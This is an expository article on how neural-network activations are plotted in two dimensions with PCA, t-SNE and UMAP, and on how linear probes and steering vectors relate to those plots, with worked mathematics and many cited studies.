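# Two-dimensional plots of neural network activations and the directions used by linear probes and steering vectors

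## Activations, directions, probes and steering vectors

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers who want to know what a network has computed about its input, such as whether a sentence is true, often draw a scatter plot of these activations. They record the activations from one layer for hundreds or thousands of inputs, project them onto a plane, and colour each dot by the property they are studying. If the colours separate, there may be a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the property. A linear probe can measure the property along that direction, and a steering vector can shift the activations along it to change the network's output.

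A two-dimensional plot of activations shows two numbers for each input and leaves out thousands. Readers need a few definitions to judge how much they can learn from it about the full space.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation. The model's design fixes d. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a course page on the geometry of representations, gives a typical range of 768 to 12,288.

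In a model with d = 4,096, the activation for the statement "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" at one layer and one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. These can be used as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Lengths, angles and straight lines in this 4,096-dimensional space follow the same formulas as in two dimensions, even though nobody can picture it. A thousand statements give a thousand points, and a plot of activations is an attempt to show some of how those points are arranged.

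Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, build the activation up by addition. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as

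h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum of (Attn_k + MLP_k) over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the vector with which the token enters the network. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Later layers take their input from this running vector, which makes it the usual place to read activations and also the usual place to change them.

A plot has to keep to one layer because, by the formula, the stream at layer 25 contains twenty more rounds of additions than the stream at layer 5. If a plot mixed the two, much of the spread would come from depth rather than from differences between the statements. The choice of token matters too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models and read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they read the activation at the last word instead, the plot sometimes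 grouped statements mainly by that word. For example, true and false statements ending in "China" formed a single cluster.

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

In general, the 4,096 numbers do not each stand for one thing. Single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated. The individual axes of the residual stream have no special status because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate the coordinate system and preserve the relevant computation. Researchers therefore look for directions that stand for concepts, instead of interpreting each number separately.

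A direction is a unit vector u, a list of 4,096 weights whose squares add up to 1. Moving an activation x along u changes many of its numbers in fixed proportions. If all the weights had the same size, each would be 1/64 or −1/64 (since 64 × 64 = 4,096), and a step of length 10 would change every number by about 0.16, some up and some down. The weighted sum u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d gives how far x lies along u.

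The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many properties of an input correspond to directions of this kind. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They counted five papers that used the term up to the end of 2022, and 447 new ones in 2025 alone. The hypothesis remains unproven, and people mean different things by it. The strong version holds that networks represent all features as directions, but there are counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are represented this way. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

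Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a GPT model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes trained to distinguish the stones of the player to move from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Only the labels differed between the two tests. Someone who plotted the activations and coloured them by black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

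The mathematical arguments for why linear structure should arise apply to the last layer, just before the model outputs its next token. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for the difference. In one 28-layer model that the survey mentions, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a related conjecture, a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another, only nearly so at best. A measurement along one direction then also picks up a little of many other features, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) lists this interference among the limits on what the linear picture can explain. Barez and colleagues call the linear hypothesis a useful approximation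 that holds in some settings, which seems about right given the evidence they collect.

### Difference of means, linear probe, steering vector

Suppose a researcher has activations for true statements and for false ones, all from the same layer and token. The simplest candidate for a truth direction is the difference of means,

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ the average of the false ones. It gives the step from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, and researchers use it both to classify activations and to steer. Divided by its own length, it becomes a direction in the sense above.

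A linear probe is a weight vector w with a threshold c. It predicts that the property is present when

w·x > c

and researchers use it to test whether a simple weighted sum is enough to recover the property from the activation. The usual way to find w and c is logistic regression, a procedure that adjusts them until the score w·x − c, squeezed into a probability between 0 and 1, matches the known labels as well as it can. With 4,096 weights to adjust and perhaps a thousand examples, a probe can fit its own training set very well by accident, so the accuracy that counts is the one on held-out data, examples that played no part in the fitting.

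A steering vector v goes into the network while it runs. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation x with

x + αv

where the number α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The purpose is to change the output, for instance to make a model's text more positive in tone.

For example, suppose each activation has four numbers instead of 4,096, and the activations average (3, 1, 0, 2) for true statements and (1, 1, 1, 0) for false ones. The difference of means is (2, 0, −1, 2), a vector of length 3. If a probe uses this difference as its weights, the true average scores 10 and the false average scores 1, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 5.5. A new activation (3, 5, 1, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 + 2 = 7, so the probe classifies it as true. Its second number, 5, is far from both averages but doesn't affect the score because its weight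 is zero. If the same difference is used as a steering vector with α = 1, adding it to the average false activation gives the average true one.

In this toy case, the same vector can be used for both probing and steering. In practice, the weight vector that logistic regression finds usually differs somewhat in direction from the difference of means.

### Reading a property and changing the output

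A probe that works on held-out data shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often treats these two claims as one. Showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation during a run and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Adding a steering vector is one such intervention. In 2024, for example, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write more about the bridge.

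Another kind of intervention replaces an activation entirely, and Marks and Tegmark used it to decide where to read activations. They gave a LLaMA-2 model a prompt that ended with a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and stored all the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapped in the stored Toronto activation at a single token and layer, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards TRUE. They repeated this across tokens and layers and found three places where the swap had a large effect: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and the punctuation after it), and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They guessed that the model stores its assessment of the whole statement at the end of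 the statement, so they took their activations from the punctuation mark.

Barez and colleagues point out that even when intervening on a direction pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may also represent refusal in other forms.

### How the plot is made

With these terms in place, the recipe is short.

1. Choose the inputs and label them, say 1,000 statements, half true and half false.
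2. Run the model on each statement and record the activation at the chosen layer and token. The result is a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
3. Compute the mean activation m and subtract it from every row. The centre of the cloud now sits at zero.
4. Choose two perpendicular unit directions, a and b, as the axes of the plot.
5. For each activation x, compute the two coordinates a·(x − m) and b·(x − m).
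6. Draw a dot at that position and colour it by its label.

The first and fourth steps require the most judgement. Researchers usually choose the axes with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the line through the centre of the cloud along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular line along which they spread out most. These are the first two principal components. If the cloud were shaped like a surfboard, the first would run along its length and the second across its width, and the plot would not show its thickness.

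PCA doesn't use the labels, which only determine how the points are coloured afterwards. If the colours separate cleanly, then truth, or something that correlates with truth in these particular statements, is among the largest differences in the data. The result therefore depends heavily on the inputs. If the statements vary more in topic or length than in anything related to truth, the plane will mostly show topic or length. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by writing each set of statements to a fixed template on a single topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]."

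The procedure needs little data or equipment. A class exercise at Northeastern University uses 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences. Students plot the activations at layers 5, 15 and 25, compute the difference between the mean activations for puns and non-puns, and test this "pun direction" on held-out sentences. The held-out test guards against reading too much into a plot of about fifty points.

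### Where the plots came from

The practice is much older than today's language models. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in simple artificial sentences. Such a network receives its previous internal state as an extra input with each new word. Elman recorded the network's 150 internal numbers at each of 27,354 words, averaged them for each of the 29 words in the vocabulary, and displayed the results as a tree that grouped words with similar averages. Verbs and nouns fell on separate branches, as did living things and objects, though the input did not label these categories.

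A year later, Elman (1991) plotted planes in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. He trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses. Seventy dimensions were too many to view directly, and the interesting ones might not line up with single units, so he used PCA to draw the path of the network's state as it processed a sentence word by word. The plane of components 1 and 3 separated verbs by whether they take an object. To show how the network handled a clause inside a clause, he used components 1 and 11. PCA orders components by how much variation they capture, so the eleventh captures no more than any of the first ten, and a plot of only the first two would have missed what he wanted to show. He also reminded readers that they were seeing only 2 of the 70 dimensions.

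The plot that made the idea widely known shows word vectors, which are simpler than activations because each word has the same vector in every sentence. It appeared in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), which used PCA to project 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals onto two dimensions. The training had included no explicit information about what a capital is. With the same vectors, Madrid minus Spain plus France gave a result closer to Paris than to any other word, as expected if the vector from a country to its capital is roughly the same for every country. Later tests gave weaker support for the general claim. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a comparable set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger and more varied one.

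Probes became a standard tool in the second half of the 2010s, and plots of activations from large language models drew wide attention in 2023, when Marks and Tegmark published theirs of true and false statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reported a two-dimensional subspace that separates true from false statements in models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied how such a separation could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but true and false statements became linearly separable only over a much longer period of training.

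## What a two-dimensional projection keeps and loses

From Elman's planes of 1991 to the plots of true and false statements, researchers have mostly turned activations into dots with the same calculation, a linear projection. They take the two perpendicular unit directions that serve as axes, a and b, and write them side by side as the columns of a table U with d rows and 2 columns. The dot for an activation x then has the position

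z = Uᵀ(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the plotted activations and Uᵀ is U turned on its side, with a and b as its rows. The formula is shorthand for the two weighted sums a·(x − μ) and b·(x − μ). Because it uses only subtraction and weighted sums, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out which features of the plot also hold in the full space.

### Distances

Let y = x − x′ be the step between two activations. The average μ cancels in the subtraction, so the step between their dots is Uᵀy. To compare the two lengths, add 4,094 more unit directions to a and b, all perpendicular to one another, so that together they form a complete set of axes for a 4,096-dimensional space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of y is the sum of its 4,096 squared coordinates along these axes. The squared length of the step in the plot is the sum of only two of them, those along a and b. Squares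 are never negative, so

‖Uᵀy‖ ≤ ‖y‖

Projection can therefore shrink the distance between two activations but never increase it. If two dots on the plot are 5 units apart, their activations are at least 5 units apart. If two dots coincide, their activations could be identical or hundreds of units apart.

### Separating lines

Suppose a straight line separates the orange dots from the blue ones. The line has an equation g·z = t, where g is a pair of numbers, and the orange dots are those with g·z > t. Substituting the formula for z gives

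g·z = g·Uᵀ(x − μ) = (Ug)·(x − μ)

The vector w = Ug = g₁a + g₂b has d entries. The orange activations are exactly those with w·x > t + w·μ, so w is the weight vector of a linear probe that classifies every plotted activation correctly. The probe's boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In three dimensions, it would be a plane perpendicular to the page that passes through the line.

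If a straight line separates the colours in the plot, a hyperplane separates the plotted activations in the full space, though it may not separate new ones. When there are fewer points than dimensions, this means little, because a hyperplane can separate the points under any labelling, even a random one, unless they are arranged in some special way. Separation is much more surprising in a plane chosen without looking at the labels.

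Two groups of activations that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable in the full space. Suppose all the true statements have activations near (0, 0, 1) and all the false ones near (0, 0, −1). The two groups overlap in a plot of the first two coordinates, but a probe that uses only the third classifies every statement correctly. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) give a real example from genetics in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of plotting methods. They plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations on the first two principal components, which captured 5.8% of the variance. One group overlapped with others in this plot but was separated from them along the third component.

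### Directions as arrows

A direction v has no position, so we project it without subtracting an average. The result is the arrow Uᵀv = (a·v, b·v). Its length, which we call the visible length of v, equals the cosine of the angle between v and the plane. A direction in the plane has visible length 1, one at 60 degrees to the plane has visible length 0.5, and one perpendicular to the plane appears as a point.

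Researchers often rescale arrows to make them stand out against the cloud of dots. After rescaling, an arrow with visible length 0.05 can look like one with 0.95, so readers need the original length to tell them apart.

Without it, they also can't judge the angle between two directions. Take

v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 and w = (1, 0, −1)/√2

The directions v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 and w = (1, 0, −1)/√2 are perpendicular, because their dot product v·w is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. But in a plot of the first two coordinates, both become the arrow (0.71, 0), so they look like the same direction. A plot can also exaggerate a difference. The directions (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995) are only about 11 degrees apart, but their arrows point in opposite directions.

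The visible lengths of the arrows limit how large the error can be. Let p and q be the arrows of two unit directions v and w. Then v·w, the cosine of the true angle, is p·q plus a contribution from the parts of v and w outside the plane. Those parts have lengths √(1 − ‖p‖²) and √(1 − ‖q‖²), so the absolute value of their contribution is at most the product of these lengths. The following ranges come from this bound.

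| Visible length of both arrows | True angle if the arrows coincide | True angle if the arrows are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0° to 36° | 84° to 96° |
| 0.71 | 0° to 90° | 60° to 120° |
| 0.30 | 0° to 145° | 24° to 156° |
| 0.02 | 0° to 178° | 2° to 178° |

At 0.95, the plot gives a fair idea of the angle. At 0.30, it gives very little.

Plotting software often stretches one axis to fill the frame, which changes the angles between arrows and the distances between dots. De Bodt and colleagues recommend equal axis scales to avoid distorting the distances. A separating line remains straight after stretching and keeps the same dots on each side.

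### Steering vectors and probe boundaries in the plot

When a researcher adds a steering vector v with strength α to an activation, the dot moves to

Uᵀ(x + αv − μ) = z + αUᵀv

The shift αUᵀv doesn't depend on x, so every dot moves the same distance in the same direction and the cloud keeps its shape. This holds at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, as long as the plane and μ don't change. At later layers, the shift generally differs between inputs because the network transforms the activations nonlinearly.

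When the arrow carries the false dots onto the true cloud, the shifted activations match the true ones in only two coordinates and may be far from them in the other 4,094. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the network now processes the false statements as it does true ones. Suppose the clouds are 5 units apart in the plot and v is a unit vector with visible length 0.1. Even if its arrow points straight from the false cloud to the true one, the researcher needs α = 50 to bring them together. The activations then move 50 units, almost entirely outside the plane of the plot, and may end up in a region that the network never reaches on ordinary text.

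A probe's boundary is harder to draw. Split the weight vector w into the part that lies in the plane and the remainder r, which is perpendicular to it. The score of an activation is then

w·x = w·μ + (Uᵀw)·z + r·(x − μ)

The last term depends on coordinates that the plot leaves out. If w lies in the plane, r is zero, so the term disappears and the boundary is a line perpendicular to the arrow Uᵀw. Otherwise, no line in the plot can represent the boundary, because activations plotted at the same point can fall on opposite sides of it.

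For example, let w = (1, 0, 1)/√2, and let the threshold and μ both be zero. The activations (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) are both plotted at (1, 0) in the plane of the first two coordinates. Their scores are 2.12 and −0.71, so the probe puts them in different classes. A line drawn in the plane for such a probe shows the boundary only for activations with r·(x − μ) = 0, so dots on the "wrong" side are not necessarily probe errors.

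### Why someone has to choose the plane

In 4,096 dimensions, a plane picked at random almost always loses nearly all of a given direction's length. The squared coordinates of a unit direction along any complete set of perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are random, then by symmetry each squared coordinate averages 1/4,096. A plane has two axes, so a random one keeps on average 2/4,096 of the squared length, which corresponds to a visible length (the length of the direction's projection onto the plane) of about 0.02. The chance that the visible length exceeds L is (1 − L²)^((d−2)/2), which is about one in a billion for L = 0.1 and d = 4,096.

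Enlarging the plot can't undo this shrinkage, because the scatter within each class doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose the activations of each class vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two averages are 10 units apart. A plane that contains the line between the averages shows two clouds with a wide gap. In a random plane, each cloud still has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, but the averages are typically only 0.22 units apart, so the two clouds look like one. For a typical random plane to show a gap of 4 standard deviations, the averages would have to be about 180 units apart in the full space.

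A random plane usually shows a round, featureless blob. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Roughly, this is because a coordinate along a random direction is a sum of thousands of small terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the terms look like. One version of the theorem, described in *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012), requires most data points to have about the same length and most pairs to be nearly perpendicular.

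Diaconis and Freedman studied projections onto a line in most detail, and *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extended the quantitative results to planes and higher dimensions. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) showed that their 1984 conditions are essentially necessary as well as sufficient. In the general result, a typical projection looks like a mixture of round Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different widths.

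A blob in a random plane is therefore not evidence that the data lack structure. The theorem also explains why projection pursuit methods search for projections in which the data look as little like a Gaussian as possible. Researchers plotting activations more often choose the plane with PCA, which maximizes variance, or by using the labels.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

Two popular methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), try to place points with similar activations near each other instead of projecting the activations onto a plane in activation space. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and UMAP followed in 2018.

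Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation behind t-SNE. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. For each point i, divide a total weight of 1 among all other points. The share of point j is proportional to exp(−D_ij / 2σᵢ²), where D_ij is the squared distance between i and j in the full space. Close points receive most of the weight.
2. Adjust the scale σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point spreads its weight over about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity.
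3. Average the share that i gives j and the share that j gives i, and rescale so that all the results add up to 1. Call the result P_ij.
4. Give every point a starting position in the plane. For each pair, compute 1/(1 + squared distance in the plane), and divide by the total over all pairs. Call this Q_ij.
5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the sum of P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij), which measures the mismatch between the two sets of weights.

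UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours and uses a different measure of mismatch. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces in which neighbours attract and all points repel each other until the layout settles. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters look tighter.

Both standard methods find positions only for the points in the dataset. Neither produces a formula like z = Uᵀ(x − μ) that assigns a position to every possible activation, so if a researcher adds a steering vector to an activation, the existing layout has no position for the result. Some variants do learn a formula, usually with a neural network, but it is nonlinear, so the same step v moves different dots in different directions and no single arrow can represent it. A straight line between two clusters in the plot doesn't correspond to a hyperplane in activation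 space either. The axes are arbitrary, since rotating the layout leaves all distances in it unchanged, and de Bodt and colleagues suggest dropping labels such as "t-SNE 1".

### Gaps, cluster sizes and outliers

Because of step 2, the size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor measure of its original spread. If all the distances inside a cluster far from other points grow by a factor of 10, the scales σᵢ grow by the same factor, and the weights hardly change as long as the cluster remains isolated. A tight cluster and a diffuse one can therefore look much the same in the plot.

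The width of a gap is just as unreliable, because of step 1. Adding a constant C to every squared distance between different points multiplies each weight exp(−D_ij / 2σᵢ²) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The plot doesn't change. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters are now barely separated in the data, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

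Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters barely stand out. They constructed such data to match a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were nearly indistinguishable. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE plots. High-dimensional data are often close to equidistant, because distances between points tend to become similar as the number of dimensions grows.

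The same property is also useful, because independent noise in thousands of unrelated dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance and so need not affect the t-SNE plot. Earlier proofs guarantee that sufficiently well-separated, round clusters in the data will appear as clusters in the plot. A linear projection gives the converse guarantee, that any gap in the plot is also in the data, but it may hide other gaps.

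A few added points can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. After they added one point at the overall average, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The added point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. In a test closer to language-model activations, they used 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the model RoBERTa. Adding 220 such points halved a standard measure of how well the t-SNE plot separated the five topics. In their preliminary tests, UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still reshape its clusters considerably.

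Exaggerated gaps in a t-SNE or UMAP plot of genetic data can make populations that blend into each other look like separate groups. According to de Bodt and colleagues, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two.

### Repeated runs and lost neighbours

Both methods can produce different layouts from different starting positions. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and measured how much the plots varied. For some datasets, even the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run.

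However, plots that agree across runs can still show false patterns. When the researchers applied UMAP to points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the runs agreed closely, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise in the sample. The researchers suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run and taking each point's median position across runs. Noise of 1 to 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on other measures of quality.

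These methods can't always preserve neighbourhoods, even though they are designed to. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represented a dataset as a graph that links neighbouring points. They proved that for the overwhelming majority of possible graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few when there are enough points. The theorem doesn't show how many neighbours a particular plot misplaces, because it counts all possible graphs equally and the graph of a real dataset may be far from typical.

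### Where t-SNE and UMAP are useful

In practice, these methods often find groups that PCA misses. De Bodt and colleagues tried six methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two principal components captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed no clear groups. UMAP and t-SNE showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE also showed clusters for individual countries. Across the four datasets in the review, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, were best at preserving overall distances.

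Such plots are mainly useful for suggesting what to check. De Bodt and colleagues found unexpected clusters of retracted papers this way, and they note that mislabelled or duplicated samples can also show up. They advise testing any such finding separately and doing further computations, such as fitting a classifier, on higher-dimensional data. A probe or steering vector should therefore come from the activations themselves, not from positions in a t-SNE or UMAP plot.

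Experts disagree about how much more one can read from the plots. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map a collection of data analyses, treats close neighbours as reliable evidence of similarity. It also lets readers conclude that two distant items are unrelated, but not that items twice as far apart are twice as unrelated. De Bodt and colleagues see no reliable information in the distances between clusters. Their position seems safer, because barely separated data can easily produce a gap in the plot.

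Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, checked seven common uses of t-SNE and UMAP plots against earlier tests and user studies. They judged the plots suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances or densities or for judging how well known classes separate. Readers are judging class separation when they look at a plot of activations coloured by whether each statement is true.

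Their conclusion about outliers conflicts with a proof by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE can't show how extreme a distant outlier is. In a sample of 5,050 credit-card transactions that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. For points far from all others, the proof and this example are stronger evidence than a general rating of the method.

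Warnings have had little effect so far. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misreadings of such plots were common. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. They also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use these techniques, several of whom regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

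## When the leading principal components line up with a concept

Unlike a random plane, the plane of the first two principal components can keep most of the length of a concept's direction, even though PCA doesn't use the labels. This is possible because a difference between two classes adds variance to the data.

### How a difference between classes adds variance

Take two classes of equal size whose average activations differ by δ. The overall average m lies halfway between the two class averages, so every activation has the form

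x = m ± δ/2 + e

with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. The vector e is the activation's deviation from the average of its own class.

The covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table that gives the variance along any unit direction u through the formula uᵀΣu. Since e averages zero within each class, it is uncorrelated with the sign in front of δ/2, and the two sources of variance add up:

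Σ = W + δδᵀ/4

W is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary around the average of their own class. The variance along u is therefore

uᵀWu + (u·δ)²/4

The second term is largest when u points along δ, where it equals |δ|²/4. It is zero for every direction perpendicular to δ.

Suppose the variance within the classes is σ² in every direction. The first term is then σ² for every u, so only the second term depends on u, and the direction of greatest variance is δ. With unlimited data, the first principal component would point along δ however small the difference was.

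If |δ| = 4σ, for example, the variance is 5σ² along δ and σ² along every perpendicular direction. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 98% of activations correctly. Yet in 4,096 dimensions the total variance is 4,100σ², so the first component accounts for only 0.12% of it. A small percentage on the axis of a PCA plot therefore doesn't mean that the plot has missed the concept, because the concept's direction only needs more variance than any other direction to be the first component.

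In real activations, other directions can also have high variance. In the same example, a nuisance direction perpendicular to δ becomes the first principal component if its standard deviation exceeds about 2.2σ. With one such direction, the concept moves to the second axis, where the colours still separate, but with two it moves to the third component, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

When a nuisance direction is at an oblique angle to δ, the first principal component mixes the two. Suppose sentence length varies along a direction at 45 degrees to δ and adds a variance of 4σ², the same as the class difference. By symmetry, the first component lies halfway between the two directions, 22.5 degrees from each. The coloured points may still separate by class along this axis, but a probe that uses it measures sentence length as well as the concept.

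The added variance also depends on the balance of the classes. If a fraction p of the activations belongs to one class, the factor 1/4 becomes p(1 − p). With 10% true statements and 90% false ones, the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the same difference between the averages adds only about a third as much variance.

### How many activations PCA needs

Researchers have to estimate the covariance matrix from a sample, so some directions will show more variance than others by chance. With thousands of dimensions and only a thousand activations, this chance variance can exceed the variance from a real difference between the classes.

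Statisticians have worked out when this happens for the spiked covariance model, in which all directions have the same variance except for a few with more. The results describe the limit in which the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n both grow while their ratio stays fixed. Let

γ = d/n and ℓ = |δ|²/(4σ²)

so that ℓ is the variance added by the class difference, in units of the noise. The first principal component of the sample carries information about δ only if ℓ exceeds √γ. Above this threshold, the angle between the component and δ satisfies

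cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

Below it, the cosine tends to zero, as it would for a random direction.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered the sudden change for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They studied the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is the variance along the first component. Baik and Silverstein (2004) covered real data and non-Gaussian distributions in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. Paul (2007) studied the components as well as the eigenvalues, for real Gaussian data, in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives an equivalent form of the formula for the angle and credits it to Johnstone and Lu.

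Two-class data don't quite fit the Gaussian version, because they form two humps along δ instead of one. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) covered this case in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, which studies a large noise matrix plus a low-rank matrix. A centred matrix of activations has this form, since each row is δ/2 or −δ/2 plus noise. If the noise is independent, with the same variance in every entry, their result leads to the same threshold and angle.

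For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, γ is 4.096 and its square root is 2.02. The class averages must therefore be at least about 2.8σ apart before the first component carries any information about δ. At |δ| = 4σ, ℓ is 4, and

cos² = (1 − 0.256) / (1 + 1.024) = 0.37

The cosine is 0.61, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees.

The difference of means aligns better with δ on the same sample. With 500 activations per class, each of its 4,096 coordinates has an error variance of σ²/500 + σ²/500 = 0.004σ². The error vector therefore has a squared length of about 16.4σ², compared with 16σ² for δ. This gives cos² ≈ 16/(16 + 16.4) = 0.49 and a cosine of about 0.70. The table gives the cosine with δ for other distances and for a larger sample, also in 4,096 dimensions.

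| Distance between class averages | First component, n = 1,000 | Difference of means, n = 1,000 | First component, n = 20,000 | Difference of means, n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 3σ | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 4σ | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 6σ | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In general, cos² for the difference of means is 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). For the first principal component, it is the same expression multiplied by 1 − γ/ℓ², which is the reduction from not using labels. This reduction is large near the threshold and negligible for well-separated classes or large samples.

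A cosine of 0.61 is still enough for a useful plot. In the example with n = 1,000 and |δ| = 4σ, the two classes' averages on new activations would lie 2.4σ apart along the first component. A threshold between them would classify about 89% of new activations correctly, compared with 92% for the difference of means and 98% for δ.

The variance along the first component is a poor guide to whether that component reflects real structure in the data. According to *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026), Johnstone and Paul distinguish three effects in high-dimensional PCA: the sample variances spread out, the leading ones are too large, and the leading components point in the wrong direction. All three appear in the example. The true variance along δ is 5σ², but the sample variance along the first component is about 10.1σ². Even pure noise, without any classes,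 would produce a first component with a variance of about 9.1σ².

A better check is to split the data into two samples and compare their first principal components. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) describes the estimated component as converging to a cone around the true direction, with a predictable angle to that direction but a random position on the cone. The components from two separate samples of 1,000 activations would each have a cosine of 0.61 with δ, but only about 0.37 (0.61²) with each other. If the two components are very different, the researcher needs more data. Agreement between them shows that the component is stable, but it may still be a nuisance direction.

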